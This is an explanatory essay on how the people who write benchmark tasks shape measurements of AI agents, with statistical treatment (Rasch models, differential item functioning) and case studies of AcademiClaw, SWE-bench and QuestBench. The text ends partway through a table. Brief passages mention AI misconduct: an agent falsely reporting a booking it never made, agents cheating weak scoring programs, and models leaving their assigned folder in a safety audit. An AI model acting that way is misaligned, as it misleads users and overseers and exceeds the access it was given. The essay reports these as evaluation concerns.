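# How the authorship of benchmark tasks affects measurements of AI agents

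## What a benchmark task contains and who writes it

A benchmark for AI agents is a collection of tasks, each with a rule for scoring the result. Researchers compare systems by running them on the same tasks. Some task authors are the researchers who publish the benchmark, and others practise the profession that the tasks come from. Still others wrote bug reports without knowing that a researcher would later turn them into tasks. In *AcademiClaw*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) presented 80 tasks that undergraduates had brought from their own coursework and projects, and believed theirs was the first agent benchmark to come entirely from students.

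### One task, from request to score

An agent is a language model that works through tools such as a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer), files and a browser. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, shows the model the request and file contents, runs the commands it writes, and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together.

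Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is one harness. Another is OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. It runs on the user's own machine, takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal, and works with models from several companies. It is the basis for a family of benchmarks, most of which have "Claw" in their names.

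In one task from *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), an agent must choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. The agent starts in a workspace, a folder of files like those a person might have on a computer, some of which contradict each other. Marlowe Bistro looks available in a stored listing, but according to one of the emails, a private party has booked it for that night. Baan Thai has a free table, but at a branch further away. Voucher terms, fees, travel times and dietary restrictions affect the other options. The agent must write a note that picks one restaurant, explains why the closest alternatives fell short, and names the files that it used to settle the budget and the timing.

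In a typical attempt, the model might use the harness to list the files, open the ones that look relevant, write the note and stop. A model judge, which is a separate language model, then marks the note against a rubric of nine criteria, each a statement that is either true or false of the agent's work. The judge rules on one criterion at a time, and Koc and colleagues count the attempt as a pass only if all nine hold. A note that recommends the right restaurant but doesn't name the file containing the budget therefore fails, as does one that recommends a closed restaurant. The task's author chose this standard, and another author might have required only the name of a restaurant.

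### The parts an author controls

*Work Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the agent from the work for which it is accountable. The model and the harness make up the agent. The task, the workspace, the outcome and the verification define the work, and people who write benchmark tasks work on these four parts.

*DSAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science work, defines a task as a triple (C, I, V): a configuration C that sets up the computer before the agent starts, an instruction I in ordinary language, and an evaluator V that inspects the result. The agent succeeds if and only if its outputs satisfy V, and it normally has no access to V while it works. *AgBench* (2026), which tests agents on personal devices, includes this restriction in its definition of a task and calls the hidden component a verifier.

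V can take several forms. PinchBench, a set of 23 short jobs for OpenClaw such as creating a calendar event or sorting email, uses three. According to PinchBench's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing*, Python functions check some tasks for particular files or content, a Claude model with a detailed rubric grades others, and some tasks use both. Anthropic describes code as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when an agent gives a valid answer in a form the programmer did not foresee. A model judge handles open-ended work better, but it can give different verdicts on the same work and needs calibration against human markers.

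Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state in which it left the environment. The scoring rule V can examine either, and the choice matters because an agent may write "Your flight has been booked" at the end of a session when the airline's database holds no reservation.

A benchmark's headline number is usually the pass rate, the share of attempts that meet a task's pass mark. With N tasks and K attempts at each,

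pass rate = (number of attempts that pass) / (N × K).

Benchmark designers also choose what counts as a pass. In AcademiClaw, a task is worth 100 points and an agent needs 75 to pass. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, compute two figures from the same runs of their workplace benchmark, AFTER. One averages the fraction of a task's tests that each attempt passes, and the other counts only attempts that pass every test. An attempt that passes nine of ten tests therefore counts as 0.9 in the first figure and 0 in the second.

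Agents do not behave identically from run to run, so repeated attempts at a task allow further measures. Suppose an agent passes a task 75% of the time, and that its attempts are independent. In three attempts, it will pass at least once (pass@3) with probability 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and pass all three times (pass^3) with probability 0.75³, about 42%. Both figures describe the same agent on the same task, so anyone comparing two benchmarks first has to check that they report the same measure.

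### Five stages, often five sets of people

Someone has to propose each task, build its environment, write its scoring rule, review the whole, and choose which tasks to keep. One person could do all of this, but that seems to be rare among the larger benchmarks. The best-known test of coding agents illustrates why.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website for hosting and discussing code. Each problem pairs an issue, which is a post that reports a bug or asks for a change, with the pull request (a proposed change to the code) that dealt with it. An agent receives the issue and the project's code, and has to write its own change.

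- **Proposing.** The person who wrote the issue supplied the problem and the words of the request. That person wanted a bug fixed and was addressing other people on the project.
- **Building the environment.** Most of it existed already. As Epoch AI, a research group that runs many of these tests, describes the set-up, the model gets the codebase as it stood before the fix, along with the issue. The benchmark's researchers turned this into something an agent can be run on.
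- **Writing the scoring rule.** The tests come from the project. Some accompanied the human fix, and whoever wrote those had that one fix in view. These tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. Others were already in the project's test suite, passed before the fix and should go on passing.
- **Reviewing.** OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a later campaign in which professional software developers screened the tasks for clear issue text and appropriately scoped tests. There were 93 of them, and three looked at each task, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page.
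- **Selecting.** Jimenez and colleagues made the first cut when they chose projects and issues. The screening made another, which left 500 tasks. This smaller set is SWE-bench Verified.

A task can gain more authors when a later benchmark adapts it. Belikova and colleagues adapted four tasks from SWE-bench Verified for AFTER. They kept each task's underlying problem and success criterion, but rewrote the instruction as a self-contained workplace request and wrote new tests. Each problem still comes from the GitHub user who first reported the bug, but that user probably wrote few of the words that an agent now reads. *AgBench* likewise draws its 60 tasks from three earlier benchmarks and adapts them to its own format while preserving their objectives.

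Benchmark builders tend to cite review as the safeguard against a careless author. Anthropic's guide recommends that two subject experts independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes, and that both be able to pass the task themselves. For AFTER, two of the paper's authors checked every task against eight criteria, including that the instruction be clear on its own and not leak the answer. Automated checks fed each scoring rule empty, constant and random outputs, and the rule had to reject all three. The human review took each reviewer about 32 hours for 382 tasks, or roughly five minutes a task. That is long enough to catch a muddled instruction, but probably not to reconsider what the task is about or whether anyone at work would ask for it, so many of the original author's choices are likely to survive.

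Benchmark builders often use models to help select tasks. They may run current agents on candidate tasks and drop the ones that prove too easy, or require contributors to show that an agent has already failed the task they submit. Whoever chooses the models for these trials therefore also influences which tasks the benchmark includes.

### Kinds of author

Labels such as "student-written" and "expert-written" usually describe the first of these stages and perhaps parts of the second and third. They are still useful if their scope is clear.

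**Developer-written** tasks come from the researchers who build a benchmark or from engineers they engage. In their comparison of the benchmarks made for OpenClaw, Lu and colleagues put Claw-Eval (300 tasks) and ClawBench (153 tasks on live websites) in this group. "Developer" here means someone who builds benchmarks, not someone who writes software for a living. SWE-bench is about software development, but it is not developer-written in this sense, because users and maintainers of software projects wrote the text of its requests.

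**Student-written** tasks are those that university students propose and draft, no matter who edits or selects them later. The main example is AcademiClaw. Another is QuestBench, a set of humanities and social science research questions that came out of the course described in *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026).

**Expert-written** tasks come from people who practise the profession or discipline the test covers. Xu and colleagues list GDPval, written by people who work in the occupations it covers, and Agents' Last Exam, written by industry experts. The distinction between expert and student authors is not sharp. A final-year student may know more about a narrow subject than a professional who left it years ago, and the QuestBench paper calls its students' questions "expert-level".

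**User-derived** tasks start from records of what people asked an assistant or a software project to do. Examples include SWE-bench and SpreadsheetBench, which Xu and colleagues trace to requests on user forums. These benchmarks differ in how much of the original request they keep. SWE-bench gives the agent the issue itself, whereas ShellBench starts from patterns in more than ten million requests and other people write the rest of the task. Lu and colleagues describe AcademiClaw's tasks as coming from end users as well, which is fair because the students submitted real assignments. But unlike people who file bug reports, the students knew their submissions were meant to test an agent.

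**Model-written** tasks are those that a language model drafts. Of AFTER's 382 tasks, 288 began as drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the paper's authors wrote 38 and adapted 56 from existing benchmarks and software projects. Calling the whole set model-written would therefore mislabel about a quarter of it. *AutoDataBench* (2026) scores agents on how well they write tasks for other models. People and language models can also share the work, as they did in designing the tasks and evaluators for *DSAgentBench*.

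The table sets out who did what in four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Proposer | Environment builder | Writer of the scoring rule | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Users and maintainers of Python projects | The projects themselves; researchers package the code | Project contributors, through the tests | Researchers, then 93 software developers |
| AcademiClaw | Undergraduates | Students supply files; the research team supplies the sandbox | Students, sometimes with revisions after review | Domain experts |
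| ShellBench | Users of assistants, by way of a model's summary | Independent developers | The same developers | Automated checks and four human reviewers |
| AFTER, model-written part | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The model's draft, after refinement | The model's draft, after refinement | Automated checks and two of the paper's authors |

"User-derived" covers two different arrangements. In SWE-bench Verified, people on the software projects supplied the request, the files and the tests as part of their ordinary work. In ShellBench, users supplied the type of errand, and hired developers invented the restaurant, the emails and the nine criteria.

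### How authorship could matter

Does the kind of author change what a benchmark reveals about agents? There are six routes by which it might.

Who writes a task most obviously affects its difficulty, since people differ in what they find hard and in what they expect a machine to find hard. Authorship also determines what work the tasks cover. Undergraduates can offer problem sets and term projects, but few have a company's accounts to close. The wording of the request may also depend on who writes it. Someone who needs a favour writes differently from someone specifying a test, and may leave out things that a colleague would know to ask about. The files supplied with the request vary for similar reasons. Real folders contain stale drafts and duplicates, which someone inventing a folder may not think to include.

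The fifth route is the scoring rule, which in the restaurant task determines whether a correct recommendation earns any credit without its sources. The last route is exposure before the test. A model's training data may already include a public GitHub issue, or a past competition problem that a student submits, along with its solution.

These routes are hard to tell apart from the outside. A builder who recruits students instead of engineers is likely to get different subjects, prose, files and marking all at once, and the benchmark's single pass rate combines their effects.

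## What it means for authorship to change a measurement

Changing who writes the tasks can lower every agent's score by a similar amount, or it can lower some agents' scores more than others'. Anyone choosing between agents cares mostly about the second effect, because it can change which agent does best. If every agent scores 20 points lower on expert-written tasks than on student-written ones, the same agent does best on both, and a buyer can use either benchmark to choose.

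### Level shift and interaction

Suppose agent A passes 70% of a set of student-written tasks and agent B passes 60%. Both agents then attempt a set of expert-written tasks. The table shows two possible results.

| Tasks | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student-written | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Expert-written, case 1 | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Expert-written, case 2 | 40% | 50% | −10 points |

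Case 1 is a level shift because both agents lose 20 points and A keeps its lead. In case 2, A loses 30 points and B loses only 10, so B takes the lead. This unequal effect is an interaction. Its size is the difference between A's two leads, which is 10 − 10 = 0 in case 1 and 10 − (−10) = 20 in case 2. The average falls from 65% to 45% in both cases, so averages alone cannot distinguish them.

Milder interactions change the size of A's lead without reversing it. These are hard to interpret from percentages because gaps between pass rates shrink near 0% and 100%, whatever the tasks are like. If the expert-written tasks were very hard, A might pass 10% of them and B 7%. A may have lost some of its advantage on these tasks, or the gap may be small only because both pass rates are close to 0%.

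### Item response theory

Testing bodies have a standard way round this problem, called item response theory, which they use for exams such as the SAT. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, each test-taker has one number for ability and each question has one number for difficulty. If p is the chance that agent a passes task j, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ_a − β_j

where θ_a is the agent's ability and β_j the task's difficulty. The left-hand side is the log-odds of passing, and its unit is the logit. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. One logit of extra ability raises that to 73%, and two logits to 88%.

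To keep the arithmetic simple, assume all the tasks in a set are equally hard. On this scale, A's 70% is 0.85 and B's 60% is 0.41, so A leads by 0.44. If every task were three logits harder, the pass rates would drop to about 10% and 7%, but A would still lead by 0.44. The very hard tasks above therefore involve no interaction.

The Rasch model has no room for case 2. If A is more able than B, A has the better chance on every task, whoever wrote it. A reversal that persists over many tasks and attempts therefore needs another term:

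log(p / (1 − p)) = θ_a − β_j + δ_{a,g}

Here g is the group of authors who wrote task j, and δ_{a,g} is agent a's extra advantage on that group's tasks. A level shift is a difference in average β between groups, and an interaction is a nonzero δ.

To estimate δ, researchers would run the same agents on both groups' tasks and find the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely, usually with a penalty that keeps δ small unless there is clear evidence for a larger value. They also have to make the δs sum to zero across agents and across groups. Otherwise they could add 1 to every agent's δ for expert-written tasks, add 1 to the difficulty of all those tasks, and get identical predictions. In case 2, this method gives A a δ of about +0.21 on student-written tasks and −0.21 on expert-written ones, with the signs reversed for B. Because these estimates are purely relative, researchers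 can't use them to tell whether the students' tasks overstate A's ability or the experts' tasks overstate B's.

### Differential item functioning

The extra term has a long history in educational testing. An exam question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if equally able students from different groups, such as native speakers and learners of English, have different chances of answering it correctly. Examiners estimate each student's ability from the whole test, then check whether group membership still helps predict the answer to that one question. For authorship, the groups consist of tasks instead of test-takers, but the calculation is much the same.

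Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, estimated a term like this for five families of language models on five question-answering benchmarks. They then rescored the models on the half of the questions that least favoured any family. The overall rankings barely changed, with rank correlations between 0.900 and 0.948. But among pairs of models from different families that had originally scored within one percentage point of each other, 30.9% to 47.1% swapped places on four of the benchmarks. That was 16.9 to 28.6 percentage points more than with random selections of the same number of questions. No family gained consistently. If the same is true of agents, the choice of task author could easily change the order of agents with close scores while barely affecting the rest of the leaderboard.

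A question's difficulty can change considerably even when its content stays the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares models' answers to the same benchmark questions in English and in other languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, 48.3% of the questions showed significant differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English, and the mean shift in difficulty was 1.14 logits. Across MGSM and a second benchmark, MMLU, the typical shift was equivalent to about 22 percentage points. Translation is a bigger change than a new author writing in the same language, so these figures are probably a rough upper bound on the effect of wording. They are also directly relevant to AcademiClaw, where 31 of the 80 tasks are in Chinese.

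An interaction can occur even if nobody wrote a bad task. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) analysed 42,180 questions from American school tests and found that many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. Similarly, an agent might do relatively well on student-written tasks because students wrote more physics tasks and the agent is good at physics. Removing the physics tasks would make the results from the two groups of tasks agree, but the benchmark would no longer test physics.

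### Predicting agents' results without knowing the author

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) applied the Rasch model to agents on four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) and GSO (making programs faster). They first estimated the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from public records of which agent had solved which task. Then they turned each task into a list of numbers, partly from a language model's internal representation of the text and partly from models' ratings of 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs. They used a regression to link these numbers to difficulty, so they could predict the difficulty of a task no agent had tried.

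In their model, an agent's ability is the sum of one number for its language model and one for its harness. This allows predictions for pairings that nobody has run, provided that the language model and the harness each appear somewhere in the data.

They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. For new tasks on SWE-bench Verified, the predictions reached 0.841, compared with 0.718 when using each agent's average pass rate. A Rasch model fitted to all the results, including the ones to be predicted, reached 0.945. For new pairings of model and harness on the same benchmark, the AUC was 0.930.

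Two of their other results bear on authorship. In a variant that used only the ratings, the problem statement alone gave 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified, and adding the state of the code, the tests and the reference solution raised this to 0.845. Much of what predicts difficulty is therefore outside the request, in material often written by someone else. When a benchmark was left out of the training data entirely, the best predictions reached only 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with about 0.91 for a model fitted to all the data. What makes a task hard in three benchmarks applies only partly to a fourth, which has different authors and a different kind of work.

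Ge and colleagues' model had no term for particular agents doing well on particular tasks, and it still sorted successes from failures well. This is only weak evidence against interactions, because most of the sorting comes from some tasks being hard for every agent. Predicting a new agent's results on SWE-bench Verified from each task's average solve rate, with no information about the agent, already gives an AUC of 0.852, so a moderate δ could go unnoticed.

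### How far one general ability goes

If one ability explained every score, δ would be zero for every agent and every group of authors. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested something close to this on whole benchmarks. They gave each model m a single capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and predicted

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

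where σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a proportion. The slope allows some benchmarks to separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do. Their data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 scores in all. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

Some of the misses had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models tended to do better. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a related analysis that looks for the combinations of benchmarks that best summarise all the scores. The first combination, on which every benchmark counted positively, captured about half the variance. The second was only borderline significant, and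 the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which were good at agent tasks and relatively poor at vision and mathematics. This is an interaction between model and benchmark, but it probably comes from the subject of the tasks and what Anthropic chose to train for, rather than from who wrote the tasks.

Later studies attribute more of the variance to the first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts its share at 75%, using 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79.4% across 12 benchmarks. Zhu's analysis is the most useful here because it includes GDPval, which experts wrote. GDPval and three other benchmarks of economic work did not form a factor of their own. A single average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in scores on these four. Using three factors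 instead raised this to 81%, but the gain disappeared with some prediction methods. At least in GDPval's case, expert authors seem to have written a test that ranks models largely as other tests do.

Question-level data leave a little more room for an effect of authorship. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared several possible structures using more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. A general factor alone predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.90, and adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised it to 0.95. So each benchmark also measures something of its own, which might be its subject, its format or the habits of its authors.

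All of these percentages depend on which models are in the sample. When old and new models are sampled together, general ability varies widely and accounts for most of the variance. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and each model's particular strengths have one of 4. General ability then accounts for 100/(100 + 16), or 86%, of the variance. If the sample includes only current rivals, and the standard deviation of their general ability is 3 points, that share falls to 9/(9 + 16), or 36%. The average scores of the six agents in AcademiClaw have a standard deviation of about 3 points. When Zhu removed the trend with release date, the first factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty was wide enough to include no fall. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reported a drop from 92% to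 64% once reasoning models arrived, but with only eight models in the earlier period and four in the later one.

An author effect is thus unlikely to put a 2023 model above a 2026 one. It could reorder this month's leading agents.

### What AcademiClaw's correlations can show

Lu and colleagues also compared the agents by correlating each pair of models' scores on the 80 student-written tasks, which measures whether the two models tended to do well on the same tasks. The correlations ranged from 0.275, for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 0.729, for Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.7, with a mean of 0.54. They concluded that the models have distinct profiles of ability and do not differ only along a single scale.

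That may be right, but each model had only one attempt at each task, and luck in single attempts pulls correlations towards zero. If R is the share of the variance in a model's task scores that would persist over repeated attempts, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) calls this share the intraclass correlation and recommends repeated trials to estimate it. AcademiClaw has no repeated trials, so its R is unknown. If R were 0.9 for both models, an observed correlation of 0.54 would mean a true correlation of 0.6. If R were 0.6 for both, the true correlation would be 0.9, and the models would have almost the same profile. Averaging five attempts would raise an R of 0.6 to 0.88.

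An agent's results vary a good deal by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that the pass rate from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points. If results on each of AcademiClaw's 80 tasks vary as much as on SWE-bench Verified's 500, the standard deviation of its pass rate would be nearly 4 points.

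The published scores also contain some suspicious zeros. On a spreadsheet task, GPT-5.4 scored 0 and the other five models scored between 73 and 80. On a calculator program, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0 and the others scored between 68 and 75. On five tasks, including these, one of these two models scored 10 or less while all the others scored at least 68. Without those five, the correlation between GPT-5.4 and Gemini rises from 0.275 to about 0.48. Dropping the worst disagreements is bound to raise a correlation, so 0.48 is not a better estimate, but the increase shows how much the correlation depends on a handful of single attempts. On another of the five, GPT-5.4 scored 0 at moving a program from one machine-learning library to another. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a possible blind spot, which a second attempt could have tested. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends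 five runs per task, after setting aside those that failed for reasons such as a sandbox crash or running out of credit.

Students wrote all 80 tasks, and estimating δ requires comparing them with tasks from a second group of authors. Even perfectly measured correlations would therefore show that some agents do better on some tasks, but not whether authorship changes the measurement.

### The experiment that would answer the question

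Medical schools have come fairly close to the right experiment, with people as the test-takers. In *Comparison of Psychometric Performance of Faculty and Student Authored Anatomy Exam Items*, first-year students sat eight exams that mixed questions by teaching staff with questions by fourth-year students. The two kinds did not differ significantly in average difficulty. In *Inclusion of MCQs written by radiology residents in their annual evaluation*, by contrast, trainee radiologists correctly answered 81% of the questions by their peers and 64% of those by their teachers. The peers' questions were also better at separating strong candidates from weak ones. The direction in which authorship shifts overall scores may therefore depend on the particular students and teachers. Neither comparison tests whether authorship helps some candidates more than others.

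For agents, the experiment would start from a fixed list of topics and have both students and experts write a task on each. Each group would need many authors, since comparing one student with one expert would only show the difference between two people. All authors would get the same instructions and time. One panel of reviewers would judge every task by the same standard, without knowing who wrote it. Nobody would discard a task because a current model had passed it. If only the experts' tasks went through such a filter, the filter could produce a level shift by itself, and it would lower scores most for whichever model the reviewers used. Every agent would attempt every task several times through the same harness.

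Fixing the topics removes one difference between authors, their choice of topic. A second version could let authors choose freely, and the difference between the two versions would estimate how much that choice matters. Researchers could also swap parts between groups, such as by having experts write scoring rules for students' requests. Ge and colleagues suggest a similar approach for coding tasks, in which researchers build variants that differ in one respect to find out which features cause difficulty and which only predict it.

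The level shift is usually harder to estimate than the interaction, because the interaction compares agents on the same tasks and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Suppose tasks' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 35 points. With 80 unmatched tasks per group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 35 × √(2/80), or about 5.5 points, so a real difference of 10 points could easily go undetected. Adding tasks or matching topics between the groups would help, but running more attempts per task wouldn't, because the uncertainty comes from which tasks people happened to write.

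A comparison of two published benchmarks lacks nearly all of these controls. Lu and colleagues report a top pass rate of 55.0% on AcademiClaw and cite a best result of 51.6% on WildClawBench, a set of 60 deliberately difficult tasks written by researchers. The benchmarks differ in subject, scoring and selection as well as in authors, so the similar results don't show that students and researchers write about equally hard tasks. On AcademiClaw, the models' average score was 76.9 on language and creative tasks and 50.6 on mathematics and science, so a different mix of student-written tasks could change the overall result by more than the gap between the two benchmarks. Raising AcademiClaw's pass mark from 75 to 80 also has a larger effect than that gap, lowering Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate from 55.0% to 46.2% on the same attempts.

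## Benchmarks written by students

AcademiClaw's tasks came from undergraduates on one university course, Large Language Model Technologies. Lu and colleagues invited them to submit problems from their assignments, research projects, competitions and personal projects. Participation was voluntary and unpaid. All contributors had used agents such as Claude Code, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) or Cursor (a code editor with an agent built in). For each task, the contributor had to confirm that at least one agent had failed it or had needed a long exchange of messages to produce something acceptable.

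In one task, the agent must produce the family tree in *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, a novel in which several generations share the same few names. In others, it must create a dance routine timed to a piece of music, build a calculator for Japanese mahjong hands, or add a memory-management feature to a teaching operating system and write a lab report on how well it works. Sixteen tasks need a graphics processor, mostly for machine learning. On average an agent worked for 11.7 minutes and used its tools 33 times per task.

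### From 230 submissions to 80 tasks

Every submission had to follow the same layout:

- **The request**, a text file that the agent reads.
- **Context files**, such as datasets, papers or starter code. These were optional.
- **A scoring program**, which examines the agent's output and returns a score with a report.
- **A description** of the files the agent should produce, the time and hardware it needs, and the aspects of the work that earn points.

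The students also had to write code to mark the answers, which is demanding work for someone who set out to finish an assignment.

The students sent in 230 candidates. Experts in the relevant subjects reviewed them over two rounds and rejected 150.

| Reason for rejection | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Scoring program inconsistent, too coarse or easy to cheat | 57 |
| Request ambiguous, or unclear about what to produce | 34 |
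| Task trivial or badly posed | 28 |
| Too many tasks on the same subject | 18 |
| Environment impossible to reproduce | 13 |

Difficulties with scoring account for 38% of the rejections. Some good problems were probably rejected because the student could not write a program that marked them reliably. Open-ended work is probably harder to mark by program, so this filter probably favoured problems with checkable answers.

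Two experts judged each remaining task independently and settled disagreements by discussion. When a scoring program gave unstable results, they invited the student to fix it and resubmit. Finally, the team ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on every accepted task to check that the whole process worked and to catch any trivial solutions. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the models they later tested.

### How six models did

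All six models used the same version of OpenClaw and had one attempt at each task, with a 60-minute limit. The table shows their results and the number of tasks on which each model's result differed from that of Claude Opus 4.6, counted from the published scores.

| Model | Pass rate | Average score | Tasks only Opus passed | Tasks only this model passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.0% | 71.9 | – | – |
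| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.0% | 68.3 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 64.3 | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 65.6 | 15 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0% | 64.7 | 14 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 37.5% | 63.1 | 15 | 1 |

All six models passed 12 of the tasks and all six failed another 23, so only the remaining 45 affect the ranking by pass rate. On eight of the 23 failed tasks, no model reached 50. On another seven, the best score was between 70 and 74, so at least one model would have passed each of them if the pass mark had been slightly lower.

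Differences between the models could also come from which 80 tasks happened to be in the set. If the tasks are a random sample of what such students might submit, a pass rate p has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / 80)

which is 5.6 percentage points for the two Claude models. This already includes the luck of single attempts. The 95% interval runs from about 44% to 66% for Opus and from about 27% to 48% for MiniMax. These overlap, but comparing the intervals wastes information, because both models attempted the same tasks.

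It's better to compare two models only on the tasks where they disagreed. Opus and MiniMax disagreed on 16, and Opus won 15 of them. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 0.05% of the time. The figure is 0.4% for Opus against Qwen, 4% against GPT-5.4 and 9% against Gemini. Sonnet's results are similar, at 0.3% against MiniMax, 0.8% against Qwen, 5% against GPT-5.4 and 11% against Gemini.

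Both Claude models were very probably better than Qwen and MiniMax on this kind of task. Their lead over GPT-5.4 is borderline, especially since one of the eight comparisons could look impressive by chance. Their lead over Gemini could well be luck. The order of the other four models is very uncertain. GPT-5.4 passed 34 tasks, including 14 that Gemini failed, and Gemini passed 35, including 15 that GPT-5.4 failed.

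Even these calculations are a little optimistic, because they treat the tasks as independent. Judging by their names, two tasks come from the same operating-systems lab and two from homework on the same image-matching algorithm. Another five are standard exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. A model that is bad at one task in a group is probably bad at the others in that group, so the benchmark provides somewhat less evidence than 80 unrelated tasks would.

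Lu and colleagues also recorded how much text each model processed, measured in tokens, which are fragments of words. Gemini used 2.86 million tokens per task, more than five times as many as GPT-5.4, for nearly the same pass rate. Across all 480 attempts the correlation between tokens and score was −0.03. The team concluded that depth of reasoning matters more than the amount of computation. I'd be

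 wary of that inference, because hard tasks tend to attract more tokens and earn lower scores, which could hide any benefit from extra effort on a given task.

The team added its own safety audit, which applied the same rules to every task. The models differed most in whether they stayed inside their assigned folder. Sonnet scored 84.6 out of 100 on this, and Gemini scored 31.6.

Nobody appears to have published AcademiClaw results for newer models. The nearest evidence comes from WildClawBench, which also runs on OpenClaw. Its best score was 51.6% when Lu and colleagues cited it, and the leaderboard on InternLM's *WildClawBench* page now lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 67.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 64.7%. A similar gain would raise the best pass rate on AcademiClaw from 55% to about 70%. This is a rough guess because the two benchmarks score tasks differently, but current agents could probably score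 well above 55%.

### QuestBench

QuestBench also came out of university teaching, but its students were mostly not programmers. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* describes a course at Peking University in which undergraduates learned to check the work of AI systems by writing questions that would expose their mistakes. The 85 question authors named a total of 37 fields of study, which the researchers grouped into 14 domains in the humanities and social sciences. Literature has the most questions (43 of 256), followed by law (41) and history (33).

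The benchmark tests deep research systems, which search the web and write answers from what they find. Its questions are in Chinese and have short answers. One question describes a fairy tale through the dates of the Second World War, its author's other profession, and its adaptations into a film and a musical. The system must identify the story, find the usual Italian version, and report the most frequent word in Chapter 6 and how often it occurs. The story is *The Little Prince*, and the word is "il", which occurs eight times.

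Students had to write questions that needed knowledge of their field, had a single verifiable answer, and came with detailed marking criteria. They also had to record how they had developed a simple question into a difficult one. Each question was also checked for shortcuts. No web page could already give the answer by the same route, no single clue, such as a book's ISBN, could be enough to find it, and every step had to be necessary.

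A first screening removed invalid questions and those that were too easy for a search-enabled model. Each remaining question then went through three rounds of review, with two reviewers in each. The reviewers checked the answer, then the marking criteria, then whether at least three different searches failed to reach the answer directly. Students reviewed one another's questions as part of the course. A question was dropped if reviewers still disagreed after its author revised it.

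The researchers tested thirteen systems, giving each a search tool and a page reader, and set the pass mark at 60 out of 100. GPT-5.5 did best, with a pass rate of 57.58%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 52.94%. GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, came third with 35.14%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 came last with 7.81%. The reported mean pass rate per question is 16.85%.

These numbers are inconsistent. If all thirteen systems had answered all 256 questions, the average over questions would equal the average over systems, which is 28.7%. GPT-5.5 also can't have scored 57.58% in one run of 256 questions, since 147 passes would give 57.42% and 148 would give 57.81%. With 256 questions or fewer, 57.58% is only possible if the number of questions is a multiple of 33, such as 66. Claude Opus 4.7's 52.94% is only possible with a multiple of 17, and no number up to 256 is a multiple of both.

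The two best systems must therefore have answered different numbers of questions, and the paper doesn't specify which ones. The results for the four oldest systems are consistent with answering the full set, and their average of 15.2% is close to the reported mean. The nine newer systems probably answered subsets. If GPT-5.5 answered 66 questions, its pass rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is very weak evidence that it is the better system.

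### Why the research systems failed

An annotator sorted the failures of the four oldest systems into seven types by reading their searches and answers.

| Type of failure | Share of 1,457 responses |
|---|---|
| Did not find the relevant information | 32.8% |
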